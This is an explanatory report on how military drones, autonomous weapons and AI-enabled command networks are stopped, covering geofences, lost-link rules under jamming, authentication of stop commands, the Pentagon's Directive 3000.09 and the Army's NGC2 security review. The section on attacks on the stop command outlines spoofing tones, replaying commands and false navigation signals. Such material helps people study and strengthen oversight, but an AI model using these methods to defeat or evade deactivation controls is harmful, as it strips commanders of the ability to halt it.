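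Operators who terminate a flight usually lose the aircraft, and they need somewhere safe for it to come down. In March 2012 a Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the ship's automatic landing system. After several approaches, the operators flew it a safe distance away and ended the flight over the sea, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. The crew recovered the aircraft that night.

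A geographic limit, or geofence, makes a vehicle turn, land or terminate its flight or voyage when it reaches a boundary. A geofence could have kept the Fire Scout out of Washington's airspace if it ran separately from the faulty software. The trigger has to lie inside the real boundary because the vehicle may keep moving after crossing it. The Fire Scout was flying at 2,000 feet and, on the figures above, covering about 20 metres a second. If its engine and rotor had stopped, it would have fallen for about 11 seconds and travelled about 230 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. Taking five seconds to detect the crossing would add another 100 metres.

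With a time-out, the vehicle ends its mission unless someone keeps renewing permission. Suppose the control station sends a renewal every ten seconds, and the vehicle stops after 60 seconds without one. Once the commander stops renewing, the vehicle runs for at most another minute, even if no stop command can reach it. If the link randomly loses one message in five, the chance of losing six in a row is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600. But an enemy can stop the vehicle every time by jamming the link for a full minute.

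A physical cut-off can stop a drone boat without a radio signal. Motorboat drivers often wear a cord that stops the engine if they fall overboard, and a similar cord between a towboat and a drone could stop the drone's engine when the two move apart. A switch on the hull is less useful to a swimmer trying to get out of the boat's way. In combat, a cut-off that anyone can reach is also a risk because enemy sailors could use it.

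### Stopping under jamming

A vehicle that stops when it loses its signal gives the enemy a way to stop it, but one that carries on cannot be recalled. Whether it should carry on depends on how likely it is that its operator would have called off the attack after the link failed. Let *m* be that chance, *V* the value of a successful attack and *H* the harm done by one that should not have happened. If stopping gains and costs nothing, the vehicle should continue only if

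(1 − *m*) × *V* > *m* × *H*

If a correct attack is worth 10 units and a wrong one does 500 units of harm (invented figures), the expected benefit and harm are equal when *m* is about 2%. The value of *m* is probably lower than that for a drone two seconds from a tank that its pilot has just identified. It is probably higher for a drone with an hour still to fly, because the tank may have moved or troops may have surrendered.

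The likelihood of jamming does not appear in the inequality because the designers' choice matters only once the link is lost. But that choice affects how likely jamming is. If every drone turns back when it loses its signal, the enemy has a strong reason to buy more jammers.

Pilots in Ukraine steer most small attack drones by video, and the signal often fails near the target, where the jammers are and where a low-flying drone drops behind buildings or hills. Some drones therefore let the pilot mark a target on the screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone through the final stretch without a link. After its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads had detonated automatically at the chosen targets. The service had an interest in advertising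 its technology, so its account is weaker evidence than an independent test.

Most drones in the war are still much less independent than that. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, finds that most small attack drones in Ukraine are only as effective as their pilots. A growing number trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. This avoids much of the dilemma because the pilot can still call off the attack, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

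Onboard autonomy also resists jamming, but it makes mistakes that a pilot might catch. Steckler notes that an autonomous drone may have to tell a working vehicle from a wreck, or a combatant from a civilian. The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. A drone is therefore more likely to need recalling after it has lost its link, when operators can no longer recall it.

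The sensible compromise is to change the lost-link behaviour during the mission. A drone could return if it loses contact before the pilot has chosen a target, and continue for a few seconds if it loses contact afterwards. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets once communications fail. The compromise works less well for long-range weapons, since most of their flight may come after someone has chosen the target. It is easier to justify for a fixed target, such as a dockyard, than for a moving one, although civilians may still enter a dockyard after launch.

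### Attacks on the stop command

An enemy may also try to send the stop command. Older flight termination receivers respond to combinations of audio tones, which somebody who knows the combination and has a powerful enough transmitter can imitate. An enemy could also record and replay a genuine command, or send false satellite-navigation signals so that a vehicle's navigation system wrongly registers that it has crossed its geofence.

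False navigation signals can also misdirect a drone's return routine. After a US RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its communications link and then used false navigation signals to make it land there. US officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence is inconclusive.

The usual defence against a forged command is authentication. The control station and the vehicle share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from the command and a running number, and sends all three together. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ or if it has already received that number. The added data makes the message slower to send and more likely to be corrupted by interference. The table shows these effects on an invented slow link, which carries 1,200 bits a second and corrupts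 one bit in 1,000.

| Message | Length | Time to send | Chance it arrives intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 32 bits | 0.03 seconds | 97% |
| Command, number and 32-bit code | 96 bits | 0.08 seconds | 91% |
| Command, number and 128-bit code | 192 bits | 0.16 seconds | 83% |

The station can make up for most of this by repeating each message. Three copies of the longest message take about half a second, and at least one gets through 99.5% of the time. A shorter code may also be enough. An attacker who sent ten guesses a second would need nearly 14 years to try every 32-bit code. The delay is therefore minor for most vehicles, though it would matter in the last second before an impact.

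Managing the keys is probably the larger problem. If a crew loads the wrong key or the running numbers get out of step, the vehicle will reject a genuine order to stop. An allied ship in the vehicle's path may have no key. Distributing keys more widely would let more people stop the vehicle in an emergency, but it would also give an enemy more chances to capture one.

Authentication also doesn't prevent an authorized operator from sending a mistaken order. The June 2025 message to the GARC came from an operator who had access to the system. In an earlier incident with a Fire Scout, a headset wire pressed the space bar on an operator's keyboard and set off the aircraft's self-destruct procedure. The aircraft survived because the procedure required several steps, according to Fox News. Extra steps protect well against accidents, but they delay an operator who needs to destroy the aircraft.

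Designers can reduce the conflict by setting different requirements for different orders. An order to hold position is usually easy to reverse, so a single authenticated message may be enough. Self-destruction is permanent, so an order to self-destruct should require a second confirmation. An order to release the lock on a boat while people are towing it should require one too.

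## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Engineers who design the stop controls of an American weapon have to follow Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

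The directive bans no weapons, as Lawfare explains, although many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it does. It sets design and testing rules for nearly all weapons with autonomous functions and requires senior officials to approve some of them individually. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes a reconnaissance drone and probably also a program that only recommends targets to staff officers. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

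### The clauses on stopping

Both versions of the directive are based on the principle that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They differ more in the details that affect stopping a system.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| A weapon that cannot keep to the limits | Must stop, or "seek" operator input | Must stop, or "obtain" operator input |
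| Switching functions on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | The same |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles may not pick new targets | No specific clause |
| AI that behaves in unintended ways | No specific clause | Someone must be able to disengage or deactivate it |
| Faults found in service | Tests after any change | Tests, monitoring, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

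The limit on area matters most for weapons that search for their targets. After half an hour, a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour can be 50 kilometres from where its commander expected and still be within its time limit. The change from "seek" to "obtain" may also matter, because the 2012 wording, read literally, let a weapon request input, receive no answer and continue. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon that has reached its limits and cannot contact its operator has to end the engagement.

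Only the Department of Defense's 2012 text includes the rule that a semi-autonomous weapon may not pick new targets after losing its communications link. Removing the rule probably changed less than it seems. In 2012 it was a condition for avoiding senior review. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a weapon designed to choose its own after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval anyway. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction to design for that failure. Neither version specifies whether the vehicle carrying the weapon should return, circle or land.

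The 2023 text also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. The example was new, and it addresses the kind of misunderstanding that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003. It might not have prevented that loss, though, because the clause concerns the people operating the weapon, and the officer who misunderstood was at a battalion command centre.

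The "governable" principle is the directive's broadest clause on stopping AI systems. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, all of which the Department of Defense wrote into the 2023 directive. The principle requires engineers to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and requires the department to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

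The principle requires an off switch but does not require anyone to use it. It also leaves open who should hold the switch, which could be the crew, a headquarters or the programme office. "Unintended behavior" is also hard to recognise. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado seems to have worked as programmed, so an operator looking for a malfunction would not have found one.

The directive mentions how quickly a stop must work only in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including after a failure. This is the timing condition in words, with *T*(harm) as the moment when the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive gives no number for it, so engineers and testers have to decide for each weapon how much damage is acceptable and how many seconds that allows.

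### Review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them take part in both reviews: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

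Before development, the officials mostly examine plans, checking that the design will end engagements within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence that operators have clear procedures for turning functions off, that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The monitoring and reprogramming requirements were new in 2023.

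Much can happen before the first review, because formal development begins only after a project's early design work. Horowitz also told reporters that the directive does not cover "S&T", or science and technology. Breaking Defense explains that this includes field experiments, and that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage at the time.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though the design and testing rules still apply to them. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that are not meant to operate autonomously. The second is operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment. In 2023, the Pentagon added a similar exemption for weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. The fourth group is weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against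 equipment.

Patriot fits the exemption for defending bases. The exemption makes sense for saturation attacks that crews cannot handle by hand, but it depends on a supervisor, who may have only seconds to intervene in missile defence. "Equipment" presumably also includes aircraft with people in them.

Another weakness of the newer exemption is that it presumably still covers an armed drone boat defending itself after the radio link to its supervisor fails. This is because the directive defines supervision by what the designers built. The boat's engineers still have to meet the general rule on ending engagements, but the three officials need not check how the boat behaves without a supervisor.

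Whether a weapon is exempt can depend on a software setting. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to decide whether to engage. If the Pentagon intends to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. If it also intends to use the autonomous mode offensively, the drone needs senior approval. Commanders need approval to switch to a use outside the exemptions, but they can switch back at any time. After a malfunction, they could turn off the autonomous mode and keep the drone in service under closer human control.

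In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The design rules still apply, so the weapon must have a clear procedure for deactivation, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it has one before troops receive it. The 2023 text omits the 2012 text's ban on waiving the legal review. This may make little practical difference, because a separate clause and other Pentagon policies still require lawyers to review new weapons. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

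Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

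Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Section 1061 makes waivers more visible to Congress but does not limit them, and forces could field a weapon, use it and see it malfunction before the committees receive the notice. The section also does not cover weapons that avoid review because officials judge them exempt or regard a modified weapon as essentially the old one.

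### Does a retrained model count as a new weapon?

That last judgment is especially difficult to make about AI systems. For example, senior officials might approve a loitering munition for attacking missile launchers in a desert. If it mistakes fuel lorries for launchers in service, engineers might retrain its target-recognition model on new images.

The directive requires a new senior review, both before development and before fielding, when a change takes an approved weapon outside the scope of its approval. This happens when the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it has to face "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

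Retraining probably changes the algorithm, though one could argue that it changes only the numbers in the algorithm and not the algorithm itself. The directive requires testers to confirm that autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is a fair description of retraining. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether the change is substantial. The table gives the most likely answers.

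| Change to the munition | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| More images of the same launchers in the same desert | Probably not |
| Retraining for use in a city | Yes, if the approval covered only the desert |
| Fuel lorries added as targets | Yes |
| Retraining to recognise a new enemy decoy | Unclear; it depends on which countermeasures the officials considered |
| Return to the approved model, for the approved use | No |
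| Any of these in a weapon that remains semi-autonomous | No |

The change in the top row can still be dangerous. In an invented example, engineers test both models on the same 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show buses. The old model makes 500 errors, which include classifying 10 buses as launchers. The new model makes 300 errors, but they include classifying 40 buses as launchers. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 3%, yet the new model is four times as likely to pick out a bus for attack.

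The safety tests that the directive requires after a change might catch this. Testers also have to look for new "operating states", a check suited to conventional software, which moves between modes such as searching, tracking and attacking. A retrained model may have the same modes but move from tracking to attacking on different evidence. A tester who looked only for new modes would miss the problem with buses, so somebody has to test buses separately.

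The Pentagon's chief operational tester directs this later testing, so much depends on that office. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The military service that owns a weapon has to submit it if it needs approval, and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. The directive tells acquisition officials to require a written record when a weapon is exempt, but has no such requirement when a retrained weapon is judged to fall within its old approval. A programme office trying to correct a fault quickly has a reason to call the change minor.

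Sending every retrained model to three senior officials would be worse, because the faulty version might stay in use while they considered the repair. It would be better for the officials to define acceptable changes when they first approve the weapon. They could allow retraining for the same targets and environment if the new model selects no more than 1% of the buses in a fixed test. The new model in the example selects 4%, so it would fail. The directive seems to allow this approach, since it compares each change with the scope of the earlier approval.

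### Who orders a fleet-wide halt

The directive is least specific about what happens after a fault appears in a weapon that many units use. It requires combatant commanders, who direct US operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace, to use weapons in the ways that testers and senior officials approved, and to prevent unapproved uses and modifications. But it does not specify who should suspend a type of weapon, or how soon. It also does not require units to report malfunctions or set out how the senior officials would withdraw an approval.

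The directive requires the military services to monitor their weapons, but the stated purpose is to find out when a weapon needs more testing. A service could comply by ordering new tests while keeping the weapon in use.

Defenders can reply that the directive covers designing and buying weapons, and that commanders can already stop using them. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for using AI lawfully with "the human operator and the chain of command". There is also a practical argument for leaving the decision to commanders. A rule that suspended every copy of a weapon after one malfunction would have shut down all the Patriot batteries after the Tornado's loss, when Iraq could still fire missiles at the troops they protected.

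The events of 2003 support part of this defence. Commanders restricted the batteries after the first shootdown without needing a directive on autonomy. They were worse at passing on warnings, such as the one about false tracks in Jordan. A commander's power to halt a weapon is of little use if reports of the fault go to someone else. Responsibility is also divided by region, so a commander in the Pacific cannot order forces in Europe to stop using the same weapon.

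Faster reporting could prevent many repeat failures. Suppose a weapon malfunctions once in every 1,000 hours of use and 200 copies are running continuously (these figures are invented). On average, there will be a malfunction every five hours. If the force takes two days to recognise the pattern and suspend the weapon, there will be nearly ten malfunctions. Halving the delay would prevent about half of them.

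The directive would be a reasonable place for a reporting rule because it already covers training, doctrine and how commanders use weapons, as well as design. For each type of weapon, the Pentagon could name one official who must decide within a day of a serious malfunction whether to suspend the weapon, and who must tell every unit about the fault either way. The official could still keep a defensive system running under attack. The Senate's draft defence bill would address part of the problem with a repository for failures and near misses.

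### The 2026 update and the argument over definitions

The Pentagon has had a chance to fill these gaps. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered it to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz writes that people already expected an update and that everything depends on its substance. As of early December, the Pentagon seems not to have published an update, though it may have issued one without releasing it. The latest public rules on deactivation are therefore still those of 2023.

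The memorandum gives some idea of what a new text might contain. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes this to mean that users can cut off a system the moment it goes wrong. The definition does not go that far, because a patch issued a month later would also count as corrective action. The "governable" principle is more useful here because it specifically requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Replacing it with "controllable" would weaken the rule, even if the Pentagon kept the clause on procedures for switching functions off.

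The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as detecting a fault, analysing it, repairing it and recovering. This is close to what the directive lacks, but no order in the memorandum's published text uses the term. A classified annex, due by the same September deadline, may use it. The memorandum's rule that suppliers must not be able to disable military AI limits who can disable a system, but does not establish when a commander should do so.

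Some Democrats in Congress fear that a rewrite will weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable because an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it, but his argument is weaker in an emergency, when commanders may accept a less reliable weapon and officials can waive the review.

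The Arms Control Association similarly suspected that the 2023 rewrite was intended to speed up autonomous weapons by clarifying how they get approved. Clearer rules can do that and still improve safety if they also specify what a weapon must be able to do before officials approve it.

Part of the argument is about what the directive's terms mean. The directive provides for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. Yet the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which ordinarily means that a person approves each attack. Anyone who relied on that description would expect the operator to be able to refuse each attack, but the operator of such a weapon may only be able to interrupt an attack, or may have no chance to intervene.

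"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition either. Just Security reports that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the setting. That is a sensible reason not to set one level for both a missile battery and a slow-moving drone, but the Pentagon could still specify, for each type of weapon, how long an operator needs to understand a fault and stop an attack.

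A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group". In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The 2023 text rules out attacking every tank of a certain model, because a type of target is not a specific group. It is less clear whether the scattered tanks still count as a group that the swarm may hunt one by one.

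A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search an area of about 314 square kilometres for the scattered tanks. That area could also contain vehicles that the brigade never meant to attack. The commander can avoid much of the uncertainty by setting a smaller search area and a time limit before launch. Under the rule on engagements, the swarm would then have to break off at either limit unless an operator gave it further instructions.

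## Buying and authorising software: the Army's new command network

Rules on cybersecurity, buying, testing and safety govern the networks that carry orders, positions and reports between units, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Each set of rules lets a different person stop a different thing. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is one such network. In September 2025 an Army official judged an early version a "very high risk", and the Army kept to its schedule of exercises while the suppliers repaired it.

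NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, describes its four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud computing. The data layer brings information together, partly with AI, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use. By mid-2026 the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

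### The memo of September 2025

In July 2025, the Army chose a team led by Anduril to build a prototype. The agreement was worth $100 million, and the partners included Palantir and Microsoft, according to the Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025). On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo on its security.

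Chiulli had found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed. Chiulli wrote that the Army had to treat the system as a very high risk because an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access". He also complained in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

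These faults would also have made it hard to stop only part of the system. Administrators can normally shut out one group of users by changing what their role allows, but the prototype had no role-based access control, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Without logs, defenders would have struggled to tell whose account an intruder was using. A commander who suspected a break-in might have had to shut down the whole system or leave it all running.

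Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true, since the code flaws Stone lists were in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. He said the Army's process had helped the programme office and supplier to sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place", according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025).

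On 3 October, four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Reuters that the suppliers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. That pace is believable, because engineers can turn on logging and user roles quickly if the product already supports them. Checking more than 600 possible vulnerabilities takes longer, but assuming an hour for each, ten analysts could finish in about a week and a half.

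However, most of the evidence for the repairs comes from the people responsible for them. GAO reports that Army testers were pleased with the system's progress in an exercise in January and February 2026 but planned to review its vulnerabilities in later tests.

### Why the Army did not halt it

An exercise called Ivy Sting was due on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Army officials said the fixes allowed it to go ahead "without delay", according to dev.ua. Garciga argued that security work belongs early in development, and that the Army had done it then. A halt would also have kept the suppliers from learning how soldiers used the system.

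Neither argument rules out a short pause. No unit in combat depended on the prototype, and at a live-fire exercise in Colorado, crews with older equipment worked beside those using Anduril's software. With a two-week delay, the Army would probably have lost little more than a training event. By continuing, it risked letting an intruder read classified information or plant code that would remain in later versions. The repairs could not fully remove that risk, because the new logs contain no record of who got in before logging began.

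The best choice was probably to switch off the unassessed applications and keep the rest running. The Army may have done this. Officials spoke of "mitigations" but did not describe them in detail.

It can now make that kind of narrow stop automatically. Axios reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. This shortens both *T*(detect) and *T*(decide). But a false alarm in battle could quarantine a working tool, so units need someone who can quickly restore it.

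Halting the whole network is becoming harder, because the Army is giving up the old network it could fall back on. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that the Texas-based corps is receiving the new network's transport and infrastructure layers and turning in equipment from a network that dates from 2004. In an exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some soldiers still kept whiteboard maps because they were learning to use their tablets. They also had reason to want a backup because hardware overheated and connections failed fairly often, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

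A single fault could also affect more units than before. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both of the divisions testing NGC2, according to the US Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Until then, the second division had used a separate prototype from Lockheed Martin.

### Permission to run on the network

Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, which applied when Chiulli wrote the memo, engineers seeking an authorisation to operate start by rating how much harm a breach would do. They then choose and install protections, which assessors test. The authorising official can make one of four decisions.

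| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The system may run, usually for up to three years |
| Authorisation with conditions | It may run while its owners fix listed faults by set dates |
| Interim authorisation to test | It may run only for a particular test |
| Denial | It may not run; if it is already running, its owners must stop it and disconnect it |

"Very high" is the top level on the framework's risk scale. An official normally needs permission from the service's chief information officer to authorise a system with that much unresolved risk. For NGC2 that was Garciga, who later defended the repairs in public.

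Under rules that the US Army (2025) issued in July, the authorising official may have a designated representative run the daily security process but can't delegate the decision on an authorisation. This restriction prevents casual approvals, though it could delay the urgent withdrawal of an authorisation if the official is hard to reach.

The US Army is willing to deny financial systems permission to operate if they fail cyber audits, under its *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025). But a command network in battle often can't stay off for a few days, as an accounting system usually can. The authorising official also knows more about the security risk than about what losing the network would do to a brigade under attack, so the official and the commander need to decide together whether to deny permission.

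On 24 September 2025, less than three weeks after the memo, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2025), announced a new approach to cyber risk. The official chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, divides a system's life into design, build, test, "onboard" and operations. The new approach keeps the authorisation decision, which falls in the "onboard" phase, and monitoring continues throughout operations. Staff often treated authorisation as an endpoint under the old framework, according to a Navy technology officer in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*.

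Officials could always withdraw an authorisation, but with only a two-year-old assessment to go on, they had little reason to. Continuous monitoring can give them evidence the same day, but only if the system produces usable records, which the 2025 prototype did not.

The change also lets suppliers with a "continuous authority to operate" release updates without seeking approval for each one, as long as their development process and monitoring remain acceptable. Garciga said in October 2025 that Palantir's cloud service, which NGC2 relies on, might receive this authority the following week. In February 2026 a Pentagon agency extended the service's existing provisional authorisations to servers on customers' premises and in the field, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*.

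Approvals can now spread quickly between organisations too. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, directs authorising officials to accept standard security evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating the assessment. This saves time, but an error in the evidence may mislead everyone who relies on it. The instruction has no matching procedure for notifying other organisations when an approval is withdrawn. It does require suppliers to report critical vulnerabilities as a condition of continued use, so officials would have grounds to suspend a product whose supplier hid one.

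### What buyers and testers can stop

The Army is buying NGC2's data, application and infrastructure software mainly through the software acquisition pathway, a Pentagon process for delivering software in frequent, small releases. A programme normally needs a cost estimate and a strategy with a release timetable before it can move from the pathway's planning phase to its execution phase. Later, users assess whether the software is worth its cost. Officials can refuse to start the execution phase, or cut back a programme that users find unhelpful, but neither decision removes software already installed on soldiers' tablets.

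Soldiers had the NGC2 software before officials reached the main decision point. GAO reports that the planning phase began in September 2024 and that the Army expected to leave it by the end of September 2026. By then, two divisions had spent about a year using prototypes. GAO also found that the Army had no full schedule or lifetime cost estimate for NGC2, although equipping one division costs over $1 billion. Without these, it is hard to estimate the cost of a long halt or a change of supplier.

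AI adds a difficulty because it depends on changing data and models as well as on code. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) takes this as its starting point. A target-recognition tool can get worse between releases because the enemy has repainted its vehicles, so an assessment tied to the next release may come too late.

Operational testers try a system with ordinary users in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for designated programmes and reports on it independently. By law, major weapons programmes can't go into full-rate production until these tests are complete. That rule has little effect on software, which a server can copy to thousands of tablets overnight. For most software, the office can only warn others, who decide whether to stop.

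The office also has fewer people to find faults. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The later budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Hegseth was right that some of the work overlapped, since the Army's own test command was already evaluating NGC2. But that command belongs to the service that wants to field the system, so it has more reason to be lenient than an independent office does.

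The September 2026 instruction may help a smaller office by having testers accept automated test results and data from real use, if they are realistic enough. Automated tests are good at repeating known checks, but they are less likely to reveal that soldiers wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles can't type a long password, a problem Axios reports with an earlier version of NGC2's tablet software.

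### Classifying one AI function

Under MIL-STD-882E, how thoroughly engineers must examine a piece of software depends on its control category and the worst harm it could contribute to.

Army leaders want AI in command systems to "enable human decisions at machine speed", according to the US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Suppose NGC2 had a tool that combined drone and radar reports, proposed targets for artillery and warned if friendly troops were too close. The tool could miss a friendly platoon, and the guns could then fire on those troops. Because people could die, the severity is "catastrophic", the highest of four levels. The control category depends on how a unit uses the tool. In the table, an index of 1 means the most work is required.

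| How the unit uses the tool | Control category | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool orders the guns to fire, and nobody can intervene | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| An officer approves each target, but relies on the tool for warnings about friendly troops | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| An officer approves, and several independent checks would catch a missing warning | 3, redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
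| The tool gives background information, and the officer needs no warning from it to avoid an accident | 4, influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |

The second row best describes a busy command post, where the officer, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, may have little information beyond the display. A programme office may prefer to call the tool "influential", because a person makes the final decision and that lower category requires less work.

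Code analysis is also a poor way to examine a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from data. Engineers could instead add independent checks and move the tool into category 3. A simple program might block any target within a set distance of a friendly unit's reported position, and the officer might confirm by radio that the area is clear.

The tool can then change category without being modified. If defenders quarantine the application that reports friendly positions, the blocking program stops working and the tool may fall back into category 2. An order to suspend one application should therefore list the others that depend on it and specify whether units should stop using those too.

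Under the standard, officials can stop a system when they decide whether to accept its remaining risk. They must decide before exposing people or equipment to that risk, and the service's top acquisition official decides on the highest risks. If engineers find a new hazard once the system is in service, officials must decide whether to accept the revised risk, but the standard does not automatically suspend the system in the meantime.

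### Stopping a contract

Under a standard clause in federal contracts, a contracting officer can order a supplier to stop all or part of its work for up to 90 days. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the contract, unless both sides agree to extend it. The government can also terminate a contract for its own convenience, usually paying for work already done, or because the supplier has failed to perform. (Terminations aimed at suppliers who limit how the military uses their products raise separate issues.)

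None of these orders switches off software that the military has already installed. If the licence is permanent, soldiers can keep using the product without support. If it is a subscription, the right to use the product may expire. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, it could become unavailable the same day.

Unsupported software becomes less safe over time. If researchers find two serious vulnerabilities in a product each month (an invented rate), the product will have about six unpatched vulnerabilities by the end of a 90-day stop-work order. The supplier may also have stopped monitoring the product and reporting flaws in it. Eventually the authorising official may have to withdraw permission to run it. A dispute about money could therefore shut down a network months later, perhaps during an operation.

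When software has a dangerous fault, a commander usually needs units to stop using it while the supplier keeps working on it. If an official stops the contract to punish the supplier, the supplier also stops repairing the fault.

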